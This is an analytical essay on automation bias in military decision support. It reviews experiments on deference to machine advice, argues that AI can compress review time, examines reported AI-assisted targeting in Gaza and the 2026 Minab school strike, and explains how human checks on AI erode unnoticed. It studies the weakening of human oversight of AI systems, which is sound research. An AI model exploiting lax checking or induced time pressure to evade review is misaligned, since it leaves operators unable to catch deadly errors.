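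The lessons that carry over to AI concern how people treated information once it reached the operations room. A false "hostile" label from a learned model would appear on the same kind of screen, and officers would have the same few minutes to act and the same reluctance to contradict a confident colleague. The Vincennes incident led the US Navy to research for years how to support decisions under stress, and that work remains relevant whatever kind of software produces the label.

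An error made by a learned model would probably be harder to trace. In 1988, investigators could compare the tapes with the testimony, show that the airliner never sent a military code, and identify one device's setting as a plausible source of the stray code. A learned model has no written rule to inspect, so its records might not reveal the cause.

A learned model might still have done better than the crew. Unlike Crowe's argument, it could have weighed the climb, the speed, the code and the corridor together, and it could have put "probably an airliner" on the large screen where the crew saw "F-14". But if its inputs had included the stray military code, it might have raised its estimate of the threat. Rogers would then have seen a higher score with no sign that it depended on one brief reply, possibly from an aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas.

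## How readily do officers and others defer to machine advice?

The Patriot and Vincennes accidents can't show how often people accept wrong data from a machine or disregard correct data. Experiments are better suited to this because researchers know the right answer, choose when the machine will be wrong and count how often people make each error.

Psychologists divide automation bias into two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice without checking it or despite evidence against it. They make errors of omission when they miss something because the system did not flag it. The destroyer's commander would make an error of commission by intercepting a fishing boat that the software had labelled hostile, and an error of omission by overlooking an attacker that the software had discarded as clutter. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject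 automated advice that is better than one's own judgement.

### A flight simulator with a fallible aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who flew a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that monitored its systems and recommended actions. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, appears to describe the same experiment in detail. Eighty students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and told them how to respond. The researchers warned this half that the aid could fail, but said that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

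The aid failed on 12 of 100 events. On six it gave no prompt, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On the other six it gave instructions that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

The students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at a little over 81% on average when it was really 94%. They still didn't look at the gauges often enough.

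Over all 100 events in the NASA report, students with the aid gave 88.7 correct responses on average and students without it gave 83.7. Those with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. In 1999 Skitka and colleagues reported that people without the aid performed better, which is true of those 12 events. The aid is worth having if all the events matter equally, but it may not be on a warship, where one of the 12 could be a missile and most of the 88 could be merchant ships.

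Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss an event the aid had missed or to follow a wrong instruction. Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. The difference makes sense because a trained person can doubt an instruction when it appears, but has nothing to question when the aid misses an event.

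Mosier, Skitka and Heers ran a similar test with pilots who flew aircraft with computerised cockpits. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this emerged only in a later analysis, and conscientious pilots may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to check carefully. When explaining their decisions, the pilots were also likely to "remember" cues that had never been there, much as several sailors on the Vincennes recalled a descent that never happened. Officers' later accounts are therefore unreliable evidence of what they checked.

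### Redirecting Tomahawks

The US Navy faced the same problem with the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that a controller can redirect to a new target in flight. Cummings, who worked on how people supervise these missiles, describes a two-part display. One side shows the missiles and targets on a map, with a time bar for launch, impact and remaining fuel. The other helps the controller choose which missile to redirect and shows the controller's messages.

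Designers had to decide how much of that choice to hand to a computer. Cummings and Guerlain planned the interface with a "decision ladder", a model of the steps people take to process information and what they know after each one. They used it to find steps worth automating, and considered it equally important to find steps that should not be automated. For instance, a computer could work out which missiles have enough fuel to reach a new target, and the controller could check the answer against the time bar. If the computer also picked the missile, it would be deciding which original target to give up, and the fuel figures would not help the controller judge that decision.

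### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

Most early experiments used small groups of students or pilots. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an adversary's. They did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a limit of seven or ten seconds.

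After each answer, most participants received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could then change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right. They also varied whether they described the adviser as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still going through it.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they could. When the adviser was an AI, the rate depended on their prior knowledge and use of AI. It was an estimated 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

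The curve measures willingness to change an answer, which is not the same as bias, because a participant who started out wrong and received correct advice should have switched. Participants also had good reason to want help, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would have given 2.5. The top of the curve is uncertain, at least for knowledge of AI, because only 25 people answered both knowledge questions fully correctly.

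People switched more often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested. But participants with below-average trust in AI paid little attention to that description, while those who trusted AI more were much more willing to follow the tested algorithm. A good test report might therefore have the least effect on officers who distrust AI, even though they most need persuading.

### West Point cadets and the wrong advice

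Soldiers might behave differently from the public. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets' results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The researchers looked for automation bias only in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide to its wings and tail. The percentages in the main results are calculated from different totals, which makes them easy to misread.

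| | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in the comparison | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to follow wrong AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Estimated rate when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Correct AI advice, but no switch | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The figures of 3.9% and 9.0% almost certainly include rounds in which the advice was right. Each cadet did five easier rounds, with a four-in-nine chance of AI advice in each, so 236 cadets should have produced about 524 rounds with advice, right or wrong. That is close to the 516 in the comparison. About half the advice was wrong, so counting only the rounds in which cadets could follow wrong advice roughly doubles the rates, to 8% and 18%. The researchers' statistical model uses only the 870 rounds with wrong advice and gives nearly the same rates. Its figures are the better guide to how often a wrong label will mislead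 someone.

The figures of about 45% are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues call them algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups rejected correct advice much more often than they accepted wrong advice. But they counted people as following advice only if they switched their answer to match it, so a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, received the same answer from the AI and kept it would count as averse.

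The counts suggest that this happened often. If about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds had correct advice, the cadets kept their first answer in 229 of them, or 89%. They can hardly have rejected good advice that often, so most had probably been right from the start. A true rate of aversion would count only people who began with the wrong answer, but the published totals do not separate them. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, saying their measure can't distinguish distrust from confidence in one's first answer. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did, but it does little to show that either group was averse to AI.

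The reason the cadets did better is less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain it, but say they cannot prove this. In the statistical model, cadets with more AI background were not significantly less likely to err, which counts against the AI part of the explanation. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right against the public's 52%, although the gap between the groups on the test remained when the model adjusted for this. They took the test three years after the public did, when AI tools were more familiar. Any of these differences could have contributed, as could the kind of person who gets into West Point.

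### A robot that guessed

Two experiments on simulated drone strikes found far more deference. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each. A symbol on each image marked it as an enemy or a civilian ally. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again, then chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them beforehand that mistakes could kill children.

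The robot introduced itself as fallible but in fact agreed or disagreed at random. The results below combine data from the different versions of the robot in each experiment.

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct answers after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

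The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than one on a screen. In the online experiment, people reversed 67.9% of their answers when a humanlike robot disagreed and 65.1% when a plain machine disagreed in a text box. People's confidence in their first answer mattered more. In the laboratory, those who kept their first answer had rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, and those who changed it had rated theirs at 49.

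Holbrook and colleagues say that participants might have noticed the robot was faulty because it disagreed with them half the time, but that would have been difficult. Participants' average confidence in their own first answers was only about 55 out of 100. Someone who expects to be right 55% of the time would expect even a perfect robot to disagree with them in 45% of cases, so this one would have looked competent. Although participants trusted the robot more than the researchers knew it deserved, their trust was less clearly excessive given what they knew themselves.

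### Why the results conflict

The experiments used different people and different kinds of advice, so the rates in the next table are only roughly comparable.

| Participants | How often they followed the advice | Did they answer before the advice came? | Could they check the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in the flight simulator | 65% of wrong instructions | No | Yes, while doing another task |
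| West Point cadets | 8% of rounds with wrong advice | Yes | Yes, against a guide |
| Matched public | 18% of rounds with wrong advice | Yes | Yes, against a guide |
| Holbrook's participants | 58% and 67% of random disagreements | Yes | No, only from memory |

Part of the gap arises because the studies calculate their rates differently. Holbrook and colleagues counted only disagreements, whereas the West Point rates include rounds in which the person had already made the same mistake as the AI. If practice scores are a guide, wrong advice changed the cadets' minds in about 11% of the rounds in which they had started out right, and the public's in about 35%. On this measure, the public is closer to Holbrook's participants, but the cadets still resisted far more.

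Differences in the tasks probably explain much of the remaining variation between the studies. In the aircraft experiments, participants who had doubts could compare the wing tips with the guide. Holbrook's participants had seen the crucial symbol for less than a second and could not look again, so the robot's advice was the only new information they had. The students in the simulator had accurate gauges in front of them, but they were also steering and were probably too busy to check them.

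In these respects the destroyer's commander is more like the people who deferred. The software's label reaches her before she has formed a view, she has a ship to run, and she can't see the evidence behind the label. The cadets' low error rate came from conditions she lacks. Her long experience and real responsibility may make her less likely than a student to defer, but no experiment described here shows by how much.

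The studies also differed in the feedback they gave. Participants in the aircraft experiments learned from practice how good they were, and in the large survey those who had done well were less inclined to follow an AI. People with a perfect practice score switched 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for people who had got every round wrong. Holbrook's participants received no feedback. At sea, an officer who lets a suspicious ship pass may never find out what it was, so she has little chance to learn whether her judgment is better than the software's.

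People often followed bad advice even when they imagined that lives were at stake. Holbrook's participants were more reluctant to change their answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian, so the thought of killing someone did affect them. But when the robot disagreed with their first answer, their final choice about whether to fire still contradicted that answer in about 62% of cases in the laboratory and 67% online. The participants could not actually kill anyone, and a commander who could might be more careful, or might be more anxious to share the decision.

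People can also defer strongly without a short deadline. Holbrook's participants could take as long as they liked over the final image. Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched about three percentage points more often in harder rounds. Those rounds had both a shorter time limit and a more obscured aircraft, so the effect of time alone is unknown.

### Is it the machine, or just the advice?

Some of this deference may have little to do with automation. In the large survey, people followed a well-tested human analyst more often than a well-tested algorithm, and preferred the algorithm only when both were still in training. The cadets in the West Point study responded to how well tested an adviser was, but whether it was human or artificial made no significant difference.

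Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, found the same in a longer study. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in a simulated command centre with either a robot or a human assistant that gathered intelligence and checked targets. They then faced an invented wartime dilemma with five options, from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. The assistant recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians.

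Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their answer: 20 of the 41 advised by a robot and 10 of the 21 advised by a human. When the assistant then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again, and 16 returned to their original answer. The dilemma had no correct answer, so the changes can't be counted as errors. The researchers had no group that reconsidered without advice, and some cadets may have had second thoughts on their own. But it is worrying that so many future officers changed their answers one way and then back within a single exercise, with no new facts.

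If people defer to machines much as they defer to colleagues, warning officers about AI will solve only part of the problem. Rogers's adviser, for example, accepted a shipmate's report without looking at his own console. Software makes such deference more dangerous because one system can send the same wrong label to every officer in the room and to other ships.

People can also rely on advice too little, as Bartlett and McCarley's participants did when judging coloured images. This is compatible with Holbrook's results, because people who are unsure how good an adviser is, or how good they are themselves, may listen too much to a bad adviser and too little to a good one.

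### Naval tasks, and what nobody has measured

Experiments on naval tasks are rarer, and they too have mostly relied on people who do not do the job. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* used a submarine periscope simulator. Ninety-eight Australian students identified ships with help from an automated adviser that was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog. Meaningful communication helped the students match their trust to the adviser's reliability, but superficially human features did not. Unlike the aircraft studies, this design captures how reliability can vary with conditions. An officer who knew only that the adviser was right 50% of the time overall would not know when to use it.

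Britain's Intelligent Ship trials, which used military advisers as operators, came closer to a real operations room. In the second phase, Dstl (2023) assessed the system's usability at four evaluation events, each with more software agents and operators than the last. Usability results help designers but don't measure deference, because operators can find a display easy to use and still accept every wrong threat rating on it. To measure deference, researchers would need to plant wrong ratings and count how many the operators accepted.

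The largest gap in the recent work is errors of omission, where people miss something because a system did not flag it. The West Point experiment could not test for these errors because participants who received no advice gave one answer and moved on. In the old flight simulator experiment, students with the aid missed about 14 times as many of the events it failed to flag as students without it. That ratio comes from one simulation and should not be applied to ships, but it is a good reason to test for omissions in an operations room.

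Machine advice is also wrong far more often in these experiments than it should be in service, about half the time in the aircraft and drone studies. By contrast, people who search sonar images of the sea floor for threats may inspect an entire set without finding one, according to *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*. An officer who has seen hundreds of correct labels may treat the next one differently from a student who has seen ten pictures.

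The results also do not extend easily to language models. In the aircraft studies the "AI" was a sentence on a screen, and Holbrook's robot used prepared remarks. A language model could answer an officer's questions about why it classified a ship as hostile. Its answers might help her find a faulty sensor, or they might give her a plausible reason to stop looking. A test in which participants can only accept or reject a recommendation cannot show which effect the answers would have.

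Most of the recent experiments show people the evidence before the advice. At sea, officers often see the software's analysis instead of the evidence, so they have no initial judgement of their own to defend. To measure the effect, researchers could give one group of officers the separate sensor reports before any label appeared, and another group only the finished track, label and score. Both groups would face the same wrong labels and missing contacts. If the second group caught fewer of these errors, the difference would show how much officers' ability to correct the software depends on seeing the sensor reports.

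## Does AI give commanders more time or less?

An officer can compare a label with the sensor reports behind it only if she has time to read them. Supporters of decision-support systems expect faster analysis to give her more time, while critics expect it to leave her with less. The effect depends largely on whether the threat or the organisation sets the deadline. Amoroso and colleagues call the time scarcity inherent when the threat sets it and induced when the organisation does.

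### Ninety-two seconds

A sea-skimming missile flies a few metres above the water, so the curve of the earth hides it from a ship's radar until it is close. Radar waves bend slightly in the atmosphere, which lets a radar see a little beyond the visible horizon. A standard approximation gives the greatest distance, in kilometres, at which it can detect an object:

4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

Here h₁ is the height of the radar and h₂ the height of the object, both in metres. A radar 20 metres above the sea can first detect a missile flying at 5 metres when it is about 27.6 km away. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile covers that distance in 92 seconds. At three times that speed it takes 31 seconds.

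The crew has less than 92 seconds to decide. Suppose they want to destroy the missile at least 10 km from the ship, to leave time for a second shot if the first misses, and their own missile averages 900 metres per second. The attacking missile reaches the 10 km point after 59 seconds, and the crew's missile takes 11 seconds to get there, so they have to launch within about 48 seconds. In that time the radar has to confirm the echo, the combat system has to form a track, and somebody has to identify it and choose a response. If eight missiles cross the horizon together and an officer takes ten seconds to approve each shot, the last approval comes after 80 seconds, which is past the 48-second limit.

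Faster software is plainly useful here, but it can only give back the seconds that analysis would have taken. A higher sensor adds time.

| Height of the radar | Greatest detection distance | Warning at 300 metres per second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m (ship's mast) | 28 km | 92 seconds |
| 300 m (helicopter) | 81 km | 4.5 minutes |
| 3,000 m (aircraft) | 235 km | 13 minutes |

These distances are the maximums that geometry allows, and a real radar may not distinguish a small missile from the waves at that range. Even so, a navy that wants to give its captains more time should consider aircraft and data links as well as AI.

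Fast analysis also doesn't help with an object that nobody has detected. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait. The Army's report found that the drone had gone undetected, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. A faster recommendation on how to respond would not have helped those soldiers, though software that recognised a faint echo might have.

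Misidentification can also create false time pressure that feels real to the crew. When the crew of the Gettysburg mistook a returning Navy jet for a cruise missile, they believed they had a deadline to respond, but there was none. If a navy speeds up its response without improving identification, its crews will have less chance to discover such a mistake before they fire.

### Does checking use up the time saved?

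Amoroso and colleagues examine whether AI would give a country's leaders more time in nuclear early warning, where a missile typically takes less than 30 minutes to arrive. AI could recognise a launch sooner and leave leaders more of those minutes to think. But a false alarm could start a nuclear war, so somebody has to verify the output of even a very accurate system. Finding out why a learned model raised the alarm takes longer still. These checks may take as much time as the software saved, or more.

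The same problem can arise on the destroyer. Suppose the crew needs 60 of the commander's 90 seconds to work out what the other ship is, which leaves her 30 to decide. Software does the work in 40 seconds, which leaves her 50. If she then spends 30 seconds verifying its answer, she has 20 left, 10 fewer than she had without the software.

She would do better with a quicker check or with help. If a lookout can tell her in ten seconds whether the ship has nets in the water, she gains ten seconds overall. If the lookout needs 30 seconds but she considers her options in the meantime, she keeps all 50. She could also check only some contacts. On these figures, she saves time on average as long as she checks fewer than two-thirds of them, but she would need a basis for choosing which ones.

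A tactical picture that sailors put together by hand can be wrong, so it needs checking just as the software's does. The Vincennes crew's reports, for example, needed a check. But sailors do part of that checking as they work, because a sailor who struggles to match a radar signal learns that the match is doubtful. When software does the matching instantly, the crew loses that warning unless the software also reports the doubt.

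Amoroso and colleagues' reply is therefore strongest for nuclear warning, where leaders would have to verify every alarm because one false alarm could be catastrophic. A commander deciding whether to make a radio call can safely check much less.

### When the organisation sets the pace

Induced scarcity usually begins when software produces more than people can review. Two reviewers who need four minutes for each nominated target can check 30 an hour between them. If the software nominates 60 an hour and their superiors want every one processed, the reviewers have only two minutes for each.

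The quality of the check may fall by more than half. Suppose a reviewer needs one minute to read the file and three to compare it with recent imagery. If she has only two minutes per target, she still needs one to read the file, so her time for imagery falls from three minutes to one. If she and her colleague insist on four minutes per target, they will end an eight-hour shift with 240 nominations unreviewed. Their superiors then have to find more reviewers, discard nominations or accept weaker checks.

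Amoroso and colleagues offer two psychological reasons why hurried reviewers may defer to the software. One comes from Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic judgement and slower analysis. Under a tight deadline, people tend to accept the fast answer by default, such as a target already on the list. The other is authority bias, the tendency to give extra weight to an authority's opinion. If senior officers readily approve the software's suggestions, their subordinates may copy them.

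Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments on identifying aircraft and simulated drone strikes don't isolate the effect of time. A better test would give officers the same contacts and advice, and change only how many seconds they have to decide.

### The disputed 20 seconds in Gaza

The best-known claims about induced scarcity concern Israel's bombing of Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The magazines +972 and Local Call published investigations in 2023 and 2024 based on anonymous Israeli sources. According to Amoroso and colleagues' summary of these investigations, the military used systems called Habsora ("the Gospel"), Lavender and Where's Daddy to list potential targets, which specialists then approved or rejected.

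The sources said that automation had raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. One compared the work to a factory and said that superiors judged the staff by how many targets they generated. Another said that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a target marked by Lavender, just long enough to confirm that the target was a man. The system reportedly made errors in about 10% of cases. Checking the target's sex would catch such an error only if Lavender had marked a woman.

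The Israeli military disputed this account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, denied that it was a list of people to attack, and said that its analysts had to examine each target independently. Both accounts could be accurate, because the military was describing its rules and the anonymous sources were describing what people did. Only the military's records could establish how long reviewers usually took, so the 20-second figure should count as a serious allegation rather than a measurement.

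If the sources are right, the number of targets alone doesn't explain the haste, because one reviewer could spend four minutes on each of 100 targets in less than seven hours. However, the figure of 100 targets a day comes from the 2023 investigation, while the 20-second figure comes from the later one about Lavender, which may have marked far more people. The reported pressure from superiors is better evidence of induced scarcity, because rejecting a target would have lowered the number they used to judge the reviewer.

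### AI in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began their air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces planned much of it with the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. According to the Bloomberg investigation *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), Maven combines more than 150 data inputs, and officials say it now sits between the first intelligence reports and the later stages of review.

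The American version runs partly on Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, according to Washington Post reporting in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). During the planning, Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The New York Times (2026) describes a narrower role for Claude, which works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not create targets directly. The two accounts are compatible, but neither shows which of Maven's suggestions depended on Claude.

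US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign and 5,500 by 11 March, an average of more than 400 a day after the first day. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said on 11 March that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

An essay in War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each decision. That figure is the average interval between strikes, which would equal the time per decision only if targets were reviewed one after another. Fifty teams working at once could have spent 72 minutes on each target at the same pace. Many reviews must also have taken place before the strikes began, since the United States had been preparing targets for a possible war with Iran for decades.

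A better sign of time compression comes from people involved in the Pentagon's internal review, who told Bloomberg that preparing lists of proposed targets took several minutes with Maven instead of the hours staff used to need. This work includes assessing how each target serves the aims of the operation. Their account covers whole lists, so it doesn't show how long anyone looked at a particular building.

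### The school at Minab

On the first day, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 teachers (Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard navy base, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency still coded it as a military target. Satellite images examined by The New York Times show that a fence had separated the school from the base by 2016. The school also had its own public entrances and a sports field painted on the asphalt.

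Several people could have corrected the record. An American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. According to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, the old intelligence was in MIDB and MARS, a newer platform that uses AI and is meant to replace MIDB. Intelligence officers are supposed to check the agency's old data against current imagery. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and the team did not review the site.

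According to CNN reporting carried by KEYT, senior commanders bypassed the targeting platform's warnings that intelligence on some targets was severely out of date, and two sources gave "expediency" as the reason. Analysts had updated the records of mobile and high-threat sites first. That order makes sense for hitting the enemy, because a launcher may move overnight, but it makes less sense for protecting civilians, who may have moved into a building since its record was last updated.

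Nobody has publicly shown that AI contributed to the strike. The Pentagon has not released its investigation, and in late October EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) still described AI's role as unresolved. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school. The wrong label was already in the intelligence that staff fed into Maven.

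Officials involved in the internal investigation nevertheless told Bloomberg that the site came out of Maven as a recommended first-day target, and that some personnel relied too much on the software. Those personnel expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. If they skipped a check because no warning appeared, they made an error of omission. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

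In March, officials had told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake. The later account probably deserves more weight because it comes from people with direct knowledge of a nearly complete inquiry, but they spoke anonymously and could share only part of what they knew. Their account is also somewhat hard to reconcile with CNN's, because a commander who has already seen a warning that a record is old doesn't need another from Maven. Both accounts can be true if the people who saw the warnings were not the ones who expected Maven to provide them.

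To settle the question, it would help to know whether the site would have been on the first-day list without Maven's ranking. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that he would be surprised if it hadn't already been on an American target list, but such lists hold thousands of sites and somebody still had to choose among them. It would also help to know whether reviewers would have looked at recent imagery if they had not trusted the software. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. Such an automatic check was evidently feasible, but that doesn't prove that its absence caused the strike.

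The evidence that leaders created the shortage of time is stronger than the evidence against the software. Officials told Bloomberg that the administration's demand for an overwhelming assault had left less time for finalising targets. Suppose an analyst needs ten minutes to compare a site with a recent satellite image. Checking 1,000 sites would take 167 hours, which 21 analysts could do in one eight-hour shift. A full review takes longer, and one person familiar with the process told the Washington Post that the volume of targets could have overwhelmed the staff. But a quick look might have been enough to identify the school, because it had play markings on the ground and the building had been there for years.

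### Do slower navies lose?

There are serious arguments for speed. Warships carry a limited number of missiles and a single hit can put a ship out of action, so the fleet that finds and attacks its opponent first may win before the other has finished its analysis. Delay is also dangerous because a launcher that survives today can kill sailors tomorrow. Two people familiar with Maven told the Washington Post that its speed had reduced Iran's ability to strike back. A navy also can't choose its pace alone. If its opponent automates and chooses to hurry, the navy has less time to respond to an attack, so the scarcity of time that the opponent induced becomes inherent for the navy.

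Armed forces are already looking for more speed. Tucker (2026) reports on one such effort in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*. The War on the Rocks essay accepts that Western forces need to match their adversaries' capabilities, but argues that democracies also depend on the legitimacy that comes from restraint. It concludes that their present procedures cannot keep up with the new tempo, so they should redesign human oversight to suit it, partly by using AI to challenge targeting recommendations.

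The argument for speed is right for missile defence, because each second of delay brings the missile 300 metres closer and the crew can't reconsider after it hits. Even so, in the earlier example, where the crew has 48 seconds to launch, a ten-second check for friendly aircraft leaves 38. That check may be worthwhile when jets are returning to a carrier, but it would take too long if the missile first appeared 5 km away. Crews therefore need a rule that shortens the check as the threat gets closer, and they should practise it in advance.

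The argument is much weaker for the destroyer and the unidentified ship. At 30 knots a ship covers about half a nautical mile in a minute, so waiting a minute seldom changes much. The commander's ninety-second deadline applies only to the intercept that the software recommended, not to a radio call or a slower approach. She should therefore question the deadline along with the rest of the recommendation.

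A fast intercept could leave the commander less time to react later. If she closes from 20 km to 5 km and the other ship then fires a missile at 300 metres per second, she has about 17 seconds of warning instead of 67. Rogers had a similar problem after he pursued the gunboats towards the Iranian coast. Speed would matter more if the other ship were about to attack, but the commander would probably do better then to prepare her defences and keep her distance than to hurry towards it.

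Some planned strikes do have fleeting targets. The War on the Rocks essay describes an invented case in which an enemy commander is about to leave a known compound. The strike would be lawful, but he is in contact with a faction that is exploring a ceasefire, and killing him would almost certainly end the talks. Faster analysis could warn the decision-maker sooner that he is preparing to leave, giving her more time to weigh the strike against the talks, but she would still have to make that judgment herself.

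An attack on a fixed building seldom has such a deadline. Surprise can justify attacking many sites at once, since the enemy may disperse or shoot back after the first explosion, but planners can prepare the attack in advance and leave out any site they haven't verified. They can also decide how to use the time that software saves. Suppose a team needs three hours to assemble a target file and one hour to check it, and software cuts the assembly to 20 minutes.

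| How the team uses an eight-hour shift | Files completed | Time to check each |
|---|---|---|
| Without the software | 2 | 60 minutes |
| With it, for the same number of files | 2 | 220 minutes |
| With it, for the same length of check | 6 | 60 minutes |
| With it, when superiors demand 16 files | 16 | 10 minutes |

The software is equally fast in the last three rows, so the differences in checking time between them depend entirely on how many files the team's superiors want. The team has almost four times as long to check each file in one row and a sixth as long in another.

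## Why can control decline unnoticed?

Control can decline without an order that would make the change visible. Officers may check a little less each month, and the unit may lose people who might have contradicted the software, while the forms officers sign stay the same. By contrast, when superiors double a team's workload, anyone who reads the order can see that each check will get less time.

### When the advice is nearly always right

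Suppose a destroyer's new identification tool mislabels one ship in ten. The watch officer spends three minutes checking each label against the separate sensor reports, so she finds an error about once every half hour of checking. The developers then improve the tool until it mislabels one ship in 200, and she has to check for about ten hours to find one. After several watches in which every check confirms the label, she skips the checks that seem least necessary, and later most of the others, so she probably isn't looking for the next wrong label when it appears.

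Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review of automation bias links consistently accurate systems to reduced checking. It also found that people with only one task relied too much on automation when its answers were complicated to verify. Answers that combine data from several sensors are complicated to verify. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about AI that writes, attacks and defends software, cites Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that automation bias occurs in experts as well as novices and resists training. A commander's experience may therefore give her little protection against it.

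Some of this reduction in checking is sensible, because a tool that is wrong once in 200 cases needs less checking than one that is wrong once in ten. But an officer can judge a tool only by the errors she hears about. If it is wrong in 2% of cases and people discover a tenth of those errors, she hears of one error in every 500 cases. She may then trust a mediocre tool as much as she should trust an excellent one. The less she checks, the fewer errors she discovers, which gives her more reason to trust the tool.

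### Skills that nobody uses

Software usually takes over the routine cases first. An officer who used to identify 1,000 ships a year might identify only 20 once the software handles the other 980. Those 20 are the ones it couldn't classify, perhaps because the sensor readings conflicted. She used to learn what an ordinary fishing boat looks like from hundreds of easy cases, which helped her notice an odd one. As her judgement gets worse, she has more reason to rely on the software, so she practises even less.

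*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recounts Bainbridge's point, made four decades ago, that when automation becomes more reliable, people have to take over less often, but in more demanding situations and with less practice. Her argument doesn't establish how quickly a naval officer's skills would fade. The rate probably differs between recognising a radar signal and judging another captain's intentions.

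A navy could easily fail to notice that an officer can no longer work well without the software, because she keeps her rank and qualifications, and a test of how well she operates the software wouldn't measure that skill. Officers who trained before the software arrived may also keep the skill for years, until they retire. Their replacements never learned it, so the replacements' performance records would show no decline.

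### Shortcuts that cause no accident

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalisation of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing its seven crew members. On earlier shuttle flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The design did not allow for this damage, but engineers examined it and judged the risk acceptable. Each safe return made similar damage easier to accept. Vaughan stressed that most of the engineers believed they were following the rules for assessing risk.

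A similar sequence could happen in an operations room. A crew is supposed to confirm every "hostile" label with a lookout. One night the rain is too heavy for him to see anything, so they accept the label without him, and nothing goes wrong. The next week they do the same because he is busy. A few months later, new sailors learn that the label is enough, and nobody remembers deciding to change the procedure.

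Scott Snook described a related process, "practical drift", in which what people do locally slowly moves away from what written procedures require. He studied a friendly-fire accident over northern Iraq on 14 April 1994, when two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters and killed all 26 people aboard. The helicopter crews had got used to entering the no-fly zone before fighters had searched it, and they used the wrong IFF code for the zone. Such habits suited the units that had them but became dangerous when the units met and each relied on the others to follow the written rules.

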